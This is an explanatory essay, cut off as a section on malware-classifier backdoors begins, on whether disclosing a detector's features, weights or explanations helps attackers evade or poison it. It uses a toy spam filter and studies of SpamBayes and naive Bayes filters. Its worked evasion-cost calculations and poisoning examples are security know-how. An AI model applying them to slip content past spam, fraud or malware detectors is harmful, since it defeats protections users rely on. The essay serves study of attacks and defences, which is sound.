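# Does publishing how a detector works help people evade or poison it?

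## What a detector is and what can be disclosed about it

A detector is a program that gives an item, such as a message, file, claim or account, a score and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. Email providers use detectors to filter out spam, antivirus companies to find malicious code, banks to spot signs of fraud in payments, and social networks to find banned content. The operator, who runs the detector, decides what to tell outsiders about how it works. Operators have good reasons to disclose something, because researchers can then look for faults, and people whose messages or payments were stopped may want to know why. But some people try to get past the detector, and they can also read whatever the operator publishes. In this field, an attacker is anyone who wants the detector to decide wrongly, by missing a harmful item or flagging a harmless one.

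The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Biggio and Roli's history *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the field's start to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could trick simple filters while leaving the email readable.

### How a scoring detector works

A detector measures properties of an item, called features, such as whether it contains a particular word. Each feature has a weight, a number that raises or lowers the item's score. The detector adds the weights of the features it finds and compares this score with the threshold.

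A toy spam filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its features are five words, each of which counts as 1 if the message contains it and 0 if not:

score = 2.0 × prize + 1.5 × transfer + 1.0 × urgent − 1.2 × meeting − 0.8 × invoice

The filter flags any message that scores 2.0 or more. A message with "prize", "transfer" and "urgent" scores 4.5, so the filter flags it. An honest accountant's note about an urgent transfer to settle an invoice scores 1.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.7, just under the threshold, so it gets through.

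SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter under the Apache Software Foundation, works the same way with hundreds of features, which its developers call rules. Its weights are public. For example, the rule DEAR_WINNER adds at most 3.099 points, and ALL_TRUSTED subtracts 1.000. The default threshold is 5.0, and the developers set the weights to produce roughly one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages.

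A person could write the toy filter's weights by hand, but this is impractical with hundreds of rules, so developers use a learning algorithm to find the weights, a process called training. The algorithm starts from labelled examples, here emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and adjusts the weights to minimize the filter's mistakes on those examples. SpamAssassin's 2.x versions used a genetic algorithm, which varies whole sets of weights and keeps the better ones. Its successor was a perceptron, a very simple neural network. Stern (2004) reports in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* that the genetic algorithm took several hours on a high-end machine, while the perceptron took about 15 seconds of processor time, which made frequent updates practical.

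Learned weights can look wrong in isolation. SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* describes two rules based on a separate estimate of how likely a message is to be spam. The rule for the higher estimate can end up with the lower weight, because such blatant spam usually matches many other rules and reaches the threshold anyway. The filter classifies a message by the sum of the weights of the rules it matches, so a published weight means little without the others.

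Spam also changes, so operators retrain their detectors, running the learning algorithm again on newer examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes periodic retraining as typical of spam filters, virus scanners and programs that watch networks for intruders. Some detectors train continuously. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) points out that continuous training helps a detector keep up with changing conditions but also gives an attacker the chance to shape those changes, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

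### Evasion, poisoning and the two kinds of error

Evasion means changing an item so that a trained detector fails to flag it. If the sender of the 4.5-point message removes "prize" and "urgent", the score falls to 1.5 and the message gets through without any change to the detector's weights.

Poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the detector learns the wrong rule. Suppose an attacker sends out many junk emails containing the word "invoice", and the recipients mark them as spam. At the next retraining, the algorithm finds "invoice" in a lot of spam and moves the word's weight from −0.8 to, say, −0.4. The accountant's unchanged note now scores 2.1, so the filter flags it.

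NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the same division, with poisoning during training and evasion once the detector is in use.

Evasion, as defined above, always aims at a miss, which is a harmful item that the detector lets through. Poisoning can aim at misses or at false alarms. A message whose only listed word is "prize" scores exactly 2.0, so planted data that lowered the word's weight even slightly would let the message pass. The accountant's note illustrates the false-alarm case. Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might want a filter to block honest mail. Users who lose too many legitimate messages may switch the filter off and then see the spam, and an unscrupulous business owner may want a competitor's filter to block customers' orders.

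In the technical literature, an attack on integrity causes misses, and an attack on availability causes so many misses and false alarms that people can no longer use the detector. NIST adds attacks on privacy, which extract the training data or the model itself. An attacker can use these to obtain what the operator chose not to publish.

### What an attacker may know

Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker might know into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the learned weights. For the toy filter, these are the sorted emails, the five words, the procedure that turned the emails into weights, and the weights themselves.

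The parts overlap, since a list of weights is also a list of features unless the operator removes the names. Huang and colleagues count only three parts. They leave out the weights because an attacker who has the algorithm, the features and all the data can repeat the training and get the same detector. Secret randomness in the training could make the attacker's copy differ from the original, but they doubt that designers should rely on it, because many random starting points may lead to the same decisions.

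Which parts are most useful to an attacker also depends on the attack. Evasion targets a detector that is already trained, and an attacker needs only its features, weights and threshold to compute a score on their own computer. The training algorithm and data matter more for poisoning, because it targets the detector that the next training run will produce.

Researchers sort attacks by how much of this the attacker has:

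- A white-box attack is one with full knowledge of the detector. It shows the worst case, which is the main reason researchers study it.
- A grey-box attack is one with partial knowledge. The attacker may know the features and the type of algorithm, for instance, but not the weights.
- A black-box attack is one with no knowledge beyond what probes reveal. A probe is an item that the attacker submits to see how the detector responds.

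An attacker without the detector's weights can train a surrogate model, an imitation of the detector, on similar data and develop the attack against it. If the attack also works on the real detector, it is said to transfer.

A "black-box" attacker knows more about the detector than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli note that the attacker always knows what the detector is for, and can infer from that a good deal about its training data. The attacker also needs some idea of which kind of feature the detector uses, since otherwise no change to an item would have a reliable effect. Researchers also define the term differently. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), a black-box attacker knows the features but cannot probe the detector, while NIST's black-box attacker can probe it but knows little or nothing else. Two success rates for "black-box attacks"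 may therefore describe quite different attackers, which matters for experiments that vary what the attacker knows to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps.

Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the learning algorithm. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They consider it more reasonable to assume that the training data stays private, because operators often protect user data for other reasons. They also warn that assuming an attacker knows everything makes a detector look weaker than it is.

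### What an attacker can change

Knowing a feature's weight helps an attacker only if they can change the feature. Huang and colleagues treat the ability to change features separately from knowledge of the detector. In email, for example, the sender has complete control over the text, partial control over the message's route and arrival time, and no control over the information that mail servers add along the way. Publishing the weight of a server-added feature would therefore help a spammer very little.

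The toy filter's five features are all words, so a sender can change all of them, within limits. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer has to ask for it somehow, though not necessarily with the word "transfer". Malware authors face a stricter limit because the altered file must still do its damage. Biggio and Roli describe adding code that never runs. This can change what a scanner finds in the file's contents, but it doesn't affect a scanner that watches the program's behaviour.

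Some features can be changed, but with difficulty. SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, the developers' case for publishing their rules, describes rules that match side effects of the software spammers use to send mail. Most spammers don't write that software, so they have to wait for its author to fix the telltale behaviour and release a new version. This can take several months, and many spammers go on using old versions for years. By this account, the rule stays effective even though it becomes known at once. The developers are defending their own practice, however, and they rely on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

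Poisoning depends on whether the attacker's items enter the training data and who labels them. Anyone can send email to a filter's users, but the users label it. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick people into labelling spam as legitimate and easier to trick them into the reverse, so they judged causing false alarms the more realistic goal for someone attacking a personal spam filter. They make an exception for webmail, where attackers can open their own accounts and mislabel messages.

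### What each disclosure hands over

An operator can usually publish some details of a detector and withhold others. The table lists eight things an operator might disclose and matches them to the four parts of an attacker's knowledge.

| Disclosure | Knowledge it hands over | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The learning algorithm, and usually how the program measures its features | The weights and training data, unless they come with the code |
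| Feature list | The features | The weights, though an attacker can often guess which way a feature pushes |
| Weights | The learned weights and, if named, the features | The training data and the algorithm |
| Individual scores | No part directly, but comparing scores reveals weights | Anything the attacker has not probed |
| Explanations | The features that drove one decision, sometimes with their weights | Features that played no part in that decision |
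| Training data | The training data; together with the algorithm and features, enough to rebuild the weights | The features and algorithm, if the operator keeps them back |
| Error rates | None of the four parts; only how often the detector fails | The reasons for the failures |
| Retraining schedule | None of the four parts; only when new data will start to count | What the detector will learn from that data |

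Someone who doesn't know the toy filter's weights can work them out from its scores. If a message with "prize", "transfer" and "urgent" scores 4.5, and the same message without "urgent" scores 3.5, the weight of "urgent" is 1.0. If the filter returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", both messages get the same answer, and comparing them doesn't reveal the weight. NIST distinguishes attacks that use scores from attacks that use only the final decision, and calls the decision-only setting more restrictive for the attacker.

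An explanation states which features drove one decision, and it can be as short as a line in an email's header. A sample header in SpamAssassin's documentation shows a total of 1.3, a threshold of 9.0 and the names of the six rules that matched. The line omits each rule's weight, but the public score file lists the defaults. The administrator in that sample had raised the threshold from the standard 5.0, and administrators can change individual weights too. So even for a detector this open, the published numbers may differ from the ones a particular mail server uses.

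SpamAssassin's developers have disclosed something under every heading in the table. Their disclosure of the training data is the least complete. There is a public collection of hand-sorted mail, but it is old, and the project also relies on statistics that volunteers provide from their own mailboxes.

An overall error rate, such as one false alarm in 2,500, gives a spammer nothing to act on, but a breakdown by language or type of message could show where misses are common. A retraining schedule is of little use for evasion, beyond hinting at how long a trick may last, but it can help a good deal with poisoning. Huang and colleagues simulated an attack on a network-traffic detector that its operator retrained every week. The attacker added slightly more misleading traffic each week, so that each retraining made the next week's traffic look normal.

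Operators and researchers disagree about how much to disclose about a detector. Some would keep it secret to make attacks harder to prepare. Others expect the rule to become known eventually and would build the detector to work even then. Still others would open it to the people it judges, so that they could find its errors and contest its decisions. Barreno and colleagues listed the value of secrecy among the field's open problems in 2006. SpamAssassin's developers have argued about it too. In SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, one of them reports, without a documented test, that a rule posted to the users' mailing list is virtually useless within a week. The positions differ on how much knowledge of the detector adds to an attack, whether hiding the rule reduces total harm, and whether partial disclosure is enough.

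## The case for secrecy: known weights make evasion cheaper

Operators who keep their detectors secret expect attackers to use any details they publish. GoCardless, which collects bank payments for merchants, tells its users that its fraud checks rely on data such as browser and device characteristics, unusual behaviour on the service, and similarities to earlier frauds. It doesn't give the exact features or their weights. It says it is as transparent as it can be, but has to "avoid tipping fraudsters off about how exactly they might circumvent our controls".

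MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, gives similar advice in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The July 2026 version recommends limiting the public release of technical information about the AI in a product, because attackers can use that information to choose targets and tailor attacks. The advice also covers researchers' names and department structures, from which an outsider might infer the techniques in use. Other entries recommend withholding production models and their training data, and returning scores with less precision or not at all. MITRE gives reasons for these measures but doesn't estimate how much they help. Besides secrecy, it recommends training models to withstand altered inputs.

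Secrecy also forces attackers to experiment where the operator can see them. An operator can limit how many probes each user sends, which slows down learning the rule by trial and error. MITRE warns that such limits may not stop an attack prepared offline on a copy of the model. An attacker with the published weights needs to send only the finished item, so the operator sees no failed attempts.

### Finding the cheapest change

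An attacker whose item scores too high can choose among many changes, each with a cost. The cost may be money or effort, or it may be damage to the item's purpose, since a spam email that no longer mentions the product sells nothing. Evasion is then an optimization problem:

minimize the total cost of the changes, subject to: score after the changes < threshold

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, formulate evasion this way as part of a game between a spam filter and a spammer. They call the solution the "minimum cost camouflage", which the spammer uses only if getting through is worth more than the disguise costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, describe a simple way to set the costs, in which each feature has a cost per unit of change and the total is the sum over all the features changed.

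The toy filter gives the message with "prize", "transfer" and "urgent" a score of 4.5. It flags anything that scores 2.0 or more, so the sender must lower the score by more than 2.5. Suppose that adding a word carries a penalty of 1 for the sender and removing one carries a penalty of 3. Removal has the higher penalty because it weakens the pitch, while an extra word can go at the bottom of the message, where few people will read it.

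| Edit | Cost | Fall in score | Fall per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Add "invoice" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Remove "prize" | 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Remove "transfer" | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Remove "urgent" | 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

No single edit is enough. Removing "prize" leaves a score of 2.5, and so does adding both "meeting" and "invoice". The minimum cost of evasion is 4, for one removal and one addition. Removing "prize" and adding "invoice" brings the score to 1.7, and adding "meeting" instead brings it to 1.3. Removing "transfer" and adding "meeting" also works, with a score of 1.8.

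The calculation is easy because the filter is linear, meaning it adds up weights. Each edit changes the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore fill in the last column of the table and work down it until the score falls below the threshold. If the attacker minds every edit equally, this always finds the fewest edits needed.

If costs differ, working down the column can lead to unnecessary changes. Here it would add "meeting", add "invoice" and then remove "prize", at a total cost of 5, although adding "invoice" was unnecessary. Finding the exact minimum is a form of the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing objects of different sizes and values, for which no known method is fast in every case. Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to whole-number steps so that a computer can build up a nearly exact answer one feature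 at a time. In their experiments, finding the disguise took less than 5 milliseconds per email when each added word cost the same, and around half a second when longer words cost more.

The toy filter also gives a rough idea of how much secrecy hinders an attacker. Someone who knows the five words and whether each raises or lowers the score, but not the weights, might choose one word to remove and one to add at random. Three of the six possible pairs succeed. Removing any one word and adding both "meeting" and "invoice" always succeeds, but at a cost of 5. Someone who doesn't know that "meeting" and "invoice" lower the score can only remove words, and needs at least two removals, at a cost of 6. Removing "transfer" and "urgent" still fails, because it leaves the score at exactly 2.0, which the filter flags.

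In this example, knowing the helpful words saves the attacker one unit, and knowing the weights saves another. Knowing the weights may help more against a real filter, which can have hundreds of thousands of features that differ greatly in strength.

A cautious attacker would change more than the minimum needed to evade the detector. Biggio and Roli find it more reasonable to assume that an attacker will make an item look as harmless as possible within a limit on changes. They call it a misconception that attackers want the smallest possible change. If the operator of the toy filter had secretly lowered the threshold to 1.5, the filter would catch the message that scored 1.7. Also adding "meeting" would lower the message's score to 0.5, well below the new threshold.

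### When the detector is not linear

Many detectors, including neural networks, do more than add up weights. Suppose the toy filter added another 1.5 points whenever "prize" and "transfer" appeared together. The message would now score 6.0. Removing "prize" would lower the score by 3.5, 2.0 for the word and 1.5 for the pair. Removing "transfer" next would lower it by only 1.5, though removing it first would have lowered the score by 3.0.

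Such a filter has no fixed table of weights, but an attacker can still use the gradient to work out how much each feature matters for a particular item. The gradient lists how steeply the score rises or falls with each feature. Dividing each slope by the effort needed to change that feature gives the same kind of ranking as in the table. The ranking is reliable only close to the starting point, so the attacker makes a change, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

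Researchers once hoped that non-linear detectors would be hard to evade. Biggio and Roli recount how Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suspected the attack failed because the detector's transformation of the features was too complicated to reverse. Biggio and Roli argue instead that the attack suited linear detectors and was too simple for a non-linear one. Biggio, Roli and others then used the gradient to evade non-linear detectors, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method against PDF detectors.

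*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a survey by Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), describes several ways of using the gradient. One of them, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, scores each feature by how far increasing it would push the item towards the class the attacker wants. The attacker increases the highest-scoring feature, recalculates the scores, and repeats this until the detector makes the wrong decision or the number of changes reaches a limit.

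Attacks that compute the gradient directly are white-box attacks because they require the detector's structure and weights. An attacker who has only the detector's scores can estimate the gradient by sending pairs of slightly different probes, but this takes many probes when there are many features. Detectors built from decision trees have no useful gradient because their scores change in jumps. According to Biggio and Roli, attackers can use more complicated searches against these detectors or calculate the gradient on a surrogate model.

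### Explanations can reveal the ranking

An operator might keep the weights secret but explain individual decisions. SHAP, a widely used method for producing such explanations, compares an item's score with the average score and divides the difference among the features. For a linear detector whose features vary independently, the calculation is simple:

SHAP value = weight × (feature's value in this item − feature's average value)

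Suppose that "prize" appears in 10% of the toy filter's mail, "transfer" and "urgent" in 20% each, "meeting" in 30% and "invoice" in 25%. The average score is then 0.14. For the message that scored 4.5, SHAP attributes 1.8 points to the presence of "prize", 1.2 to "transfer" and 0.8 to "urgent". It also attributes 0.36 to the absence of "meeting" and 0.20 to the absence of "invoice". These add up to 4.36, the difference between the message's score and the average.

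The sender now knows that "prize" counted most against the message, followed by "transfer" and "urgent", which here is also their order by weight. The explanation is less useful for choosing words to add. It attributes only 0.36 points to the missing "meeting", although adding the word would lower the score by 1.2. But a sender who can estimate how common the word is can recover its weight by dividing 0.36 by that frequency, 0.3, to get 1.2.

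An operator who lists only the top three reasons would still tell the sender what to remove but would withhold the two useful additions. Without those additions, the easiest evasion takes 6 units of effort instead of 4. Explanations are also less exact for non-linear detectors. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, but the attacker needs to know its effect in one particular message. The example shows how an explanation can stand in for the weights, but the effort it saves against a real detector depends on how detailed the explanation is and how strongly the features interact.

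### Early attacks on spam filters

Dalvi and colleagues tested their attack on naive Bayes, which was then the standard learned spam filter. Naive Bayes sets a word's weight by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. One of their collections had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages.

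The simulated spammer knew all the filter's weights and could add up to 20 words to a message but not remove any. The filter missed all 481 spam messages. In another version the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, up to 20 per message, and the filter missed 408. The legitimate mail all came from one specialist list, so words that marked a message as legitimate may have been unusually easy to find. The experiment also didn't include a spammer who knew less about the filter, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from knowing the weights.

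In 2004, *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* tested how well spammers could do if they had to guess which words would get a message past a filter. Wittel and Wu added random words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of words, and tried them on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes could classify a message as spam, legitimate or unsure. With 100 words from a dictionary added, it classified none of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and 978 as unsure. With 100 common English words instead, chosen after removing some that were typical of spam, it classified 943 as legitimate.

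Knowing that common words help was therefore enough to get past SpamBayes without access to its weights. Even after Wittel and Wu trained it on the original message, 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words got through. CRM114 caught every version, and the common words tended to raise its spam scores. Wittel and Wu suggest that CRM114 recognized sequences of words as typical of spam. They tested variations on only one message and called for larger tests, but their results show that a guess that defeats one filter can fail completely against another.

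In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test. A good-word attack adds words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. They trained two filters, each with almost 290,000 features, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters flagged 10% of the messages labelled legitimate, though some of these were spam that users had mislabelled.

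Lowd and Meek measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. The table gives their best result for each type of word list.

| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Probes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
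| The first good words found by probing | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| The strongest good words found by probing | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

Words chosen at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already adding random words to their mail. Choosing words by comparing ordinary text with spam worked much better, but the results depended on which ordinary text was used. Words from Reuters news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where an attacker needed 112, and worst against maximum entropy, where they needed 735. The pattern was reversed for words from Usenet discussions. An attacker who couldn't test the lists wouldn't know which to use.

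An attacker with the published weights could take the strongest good words from the list, and so would need no more words than the best probing attack: at most 29 against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. The strongest individual weights that Lowd and Meek report imply that the attacker would need at least 8 words against naive Bayes and 2 against maximum entropy. Compared with the best guesses, publication would reduce the number of words needed from 112 to 29 or fewer for naive Bayes, and from 149 to 9 or fewer for maximum entropy.

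Knowing the weights would also save the attacker more than 60,000 probes. Whether this matters depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 probes reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but think that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Secrecy may therefore protect small operators better than large ones, if each has its own filter. The protection is limited in either case, because a spammer willing to add 150 words can get half of the blocked spam through without sending any probes.

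### How operators can respond

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but the probing attacks got past it with fewer words because it gave some words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) likewise recommends not giving too much weight to any one feature.

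Spreading the weight more evenly also makes publication less risky. If every good word had the same weight, publishing the weights wouldn't help an attacker choose among the words, though a list of the words would still be useful. But a filter sometimes needs large weights to be accurate. Lowd and Meek expected that reducing the weights further would make their filter worse at classifying ordinary mail.

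An operator can also try to anticipate the attack. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that calculated, for each incoming message, which spam messages an optimal attacker would have disguised to look like it. The filter counted the likelihood of those originals as evidence that the message was spam. It missed 93 spam messages instead of all 481 when the spammer added words, and 164 instead of 408 when the spammer used synonyms.

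These results depend on some secrecy, though. The simulated spammer knew everything about the original filter but didn't know that the operator had adjusted it, assumptions that Lowd and Meek call unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. When the spammer could only add words, the two never reached a stable state. The added words became common in spam and stopped making messages look legitimate, so the spammer abandoned them, and they became useful again. The filter that anticipated attacks still did much better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

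The only effective response Lowd and Meek found was retraining. In another test, they added up to 100 good words to each spam message. With the strongest words, 87% of the spam that naive Bayes had blocked got through, as did more than 99% of the spam that maximum entropy had blocked. After they retrained the filters on messages that included the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much of it as they had blocked of ordinary spam before the attack.

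The attack in this test used the same list of words before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek assume and hope that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. That may be reasonable if an attacker needs 60,000 probes to find the strongest words. But if the operator publishes the new weights after every retraining, the attacker can make a new list immediately.

### Real items are harder to edit

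One objection is that attackers can't change every feature as they please. In image recognition, where most research on evasion takes place, an attacker can change any pixel to another valid colour and still have an image. Malware is harder to change without breaking it. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, changing a program's request to write to a file into a request to read it would make the program do something else. Changing an arbitrary byte could make the program crash. The altered program must also work with any input it receives on the victim's computer.

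The gradient is also less useful here. It describes the effect of a very small change, but a program either makes a particular request or doesn't, and no request is a slightly altered version of another. The gradient may therefore point to a change that an attacker can't make in practice.

Features can also depend on one another, so changing one changes others. Suppose a message's only listed word is "prize", which gives it a score of 2.0. To make "invoice" fit naturally, its sender adds a sentence about settling an invoice by bank transfer. The word "invoice" lowers the score by 0.8, but "transfer" raises it by 1.5, so the message now scores 2.7.

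The optimization can account for these limits by giving an impossible change an infinite penalty and treating a linked set of changes as one edit. Suppose the sender of the toy message that scored 4.5 can't remove "prize" or "transfer" without ruining the pitch. The evasion with the lowest penalty is then to remove "urgent" and add both "meeting" and "invoice", which has a total penalty of 5 and gives a score of 1.5. If the sender can't remove "urgent" either, the score can't fall below 2.5, and knowing the weights doesn't help.

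This protection may disappear when a filter has many more features. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' most successful attack couldn't remove any words either, but could add good words from a large vocabulary. The added words needn't look suspicious, because, as Lowd and Meek point out, a spammer can search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of them.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a malware attack in which adding text to the end of a malicious file was much easier than adding requests to the operating system, which required a specially built tool. If a detector gave both features the same weight, publishing the weight of the text would help a malware author more than publishing the weight of the requests.

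## The case for secrecy: disclosure shows where to poison the training data

An attacker who can't disguise an item well enough to evade a detector may be able to change the detector instead. Operators retrain on new items, many of which come from strangers. To poison this data effectively, an attacker needs to know which features the detector measures, who labels new items, when the operator collects them, and which user actions count as labels. A published list of weights reveals only the features. An operator can reveal the rest in a help page or a dataset's documentation without publishing any part of the detector.

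For example, to make the toy filter block the accountant's note, the attacker had to know that "invoice" was a feature and that the operator trained on users' spam reports. If the operator had trained only on its own employees' mail, junk sent to customers would not have affected the filter.

### How planted messages change a word's score

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* what such an attacker could do to SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had tested. They assumed that an organization trains SpamBayes on all the mail its users receive and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly. They also assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose its headers, and that users always label the attacker's mail as spam. The damage comes from the words in the messages, and the labels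 are correct, so checking them wouldn't stop the attack.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for a word found only in legitimate mail, and 1, for a word found only in spam:

raw score = share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A rare word appears in 1 spam message and 20 legitimate ones, and a common word appears in 50 spam messages and 950 legitimate ones. Both words have a raw score of about 0.05, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. An attacker then plants 100 spam messages that contain both words. The rare word appears in 101 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2%, compared with 0.4% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.83. The common word appears in 150 of 5,100 spam messages, or 3%, compared with 19% of legitimate mail, and its score rises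 only to 0.13.

Twenty planted messages would be enough to push the rare word's score above 0.5, where a word starts to suggest spam. The common word would take 1,112. An attacker could tell which word was easier to poison from the word counts or the training data, but not from the two raw scores alone.

SpamBayes doesn't use the raw score directly. It first moves the score towards a default value, and it moves it further for words that few training messages contain:

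smoothed score = (s × default + N × raw score) ÷ (s + N)

Here N is the number of training messages containing the word, and s sets the strength of the default. The default should protect rare words, but planted messages also increase N. With a default of 0.5 and s = 1, the rare word's smoothed score still rises from 0.07 to 0.83.

SpamBayes classifies a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, into a single number between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as unsure in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a false alarm. If the mail program moves unsure messages to a separate folder, the user has to search that folder for legitimate mail. If it leaves them in the inbox, the filter saves the user little time.

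### Poisoning with and without knowledge of the mail

Poisoning a rare word helps the attacker only if that word appears in the mail they want to block. An attacker who doesn't know which words those are can include every rare word in a planted message, and the only drawback is a longer message. This works because adding a word to a planted message doesn't change the score of any other word, and a message's overall score never falls when one of its words gets a higher score.

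Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack. They tested it on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. One version used a 98,568-word English dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. With 101 planted messages, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that this made the filter unusable.

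The dictionary did less damage than the Usenet list because it lacked slang and common misspellings. Knowing how people write therefore helped the attacker, but anyone could learn that from public posts. Keeping the filter's weights secret would have made no difference to either version. The attack is conspicuous, though, because when the planted messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training messages together.

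A focused attack uses far fewer words because it aims to block one message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that contains the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. After the spam filter is next retrained, it treats those words as signs of spam and may keep the bid out of the customer's inbox.

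In the experiment, the attacker added 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000 and had a fixed chance of guessing each word of the target message. Guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets to spam or unsure. When the attacker guessed half the words but added only 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the guessed words' scores rise a lot, while the other words' scores fall only slightly. The experiment used just 20 target messages, so the percentages are rough. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, although 300 is 6% of 5,000.

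The useful knowledge here was about the victim's mail. But an organization that trained a filter on its own mail and published the word scores would disclose some of that knowledge. The low-scoring words would include the names of its staff, customers and projects, and most of these names would be rare enough to poison easily.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact, measures the effect of each new message before the operator adds it to the training data. The operator trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares them on 50 other messages. If the message causes many more mistakes, the operator leaves it out.

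In a small test, this defence caught every dictionary attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. On average, each attack message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while no ordinary spam message added more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off could separate them. But the defence couldn't distinguish the focused attack from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the mail in the test set may share few words with that message.

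The other defence changes the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still mostly score higher. The operator trains the filter on half the data and uses the other half to find thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. With this defence, SpamBayes no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training data. Nelson and colleagues left defending against the focused attack as an open problem.

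### Early doubts about poisoning

Some people doubted that poisoning spam filters was practical. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence on filters that, like SpamBayes, learn word probabilities. He noticed that opinions matched commercial interests. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while people who made learning filters said it had little effect. Graham-Cumming himself had worked on POPFile, a learning filter.

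Much of the research he reviewed was about evasion, but one study poisoned the training data. Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam and lowered a filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested ignoring common words, or treating them as neutral, because attackers can guess them easily.

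This defence relies on attackers not knowing the less common words. Graham-Cumming quotes a similar argument from 2002 by Paul Graham, an early advocate of learning filters. Graham argued that the words that best identify legitimate mail are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms the recipient uses at work. These words differ for each person, and he thought spammers had no way to learn them. But the contractor in the focused attack knows some of them, and a published list of word scores would reveal them to everyone else.

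Graham-Cumming also tried his own attack, which exploited the way his filter trained on every message it received, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it spam messages whose bodies contained a single made-up word. Each new word slightly lowered the spam probability of all the others, so real spam would eventually look less suspicious. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. An operator could stop it by deleting rare words from the filter's records or by no longer training the filter on its own verdicts.

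He concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". That fairly describes his own attack, which aimed to cause misses. It fits the later dictionary attack less well, because about 100 messages were enough to cause false alarms, though an operator could defeat that attack too. The focused attack is harder to dismiss because it takes only a few hundred messages and neither tested defence solves it.

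### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Malware classifiers face a similar risk. Security companies need millions of labelled files to train them, and many companies get files from services where anyone can upload a program. These services label each file by running several antivirus products on it. An attacker can therefore choose which files to upload but doesn't directly control their labels.

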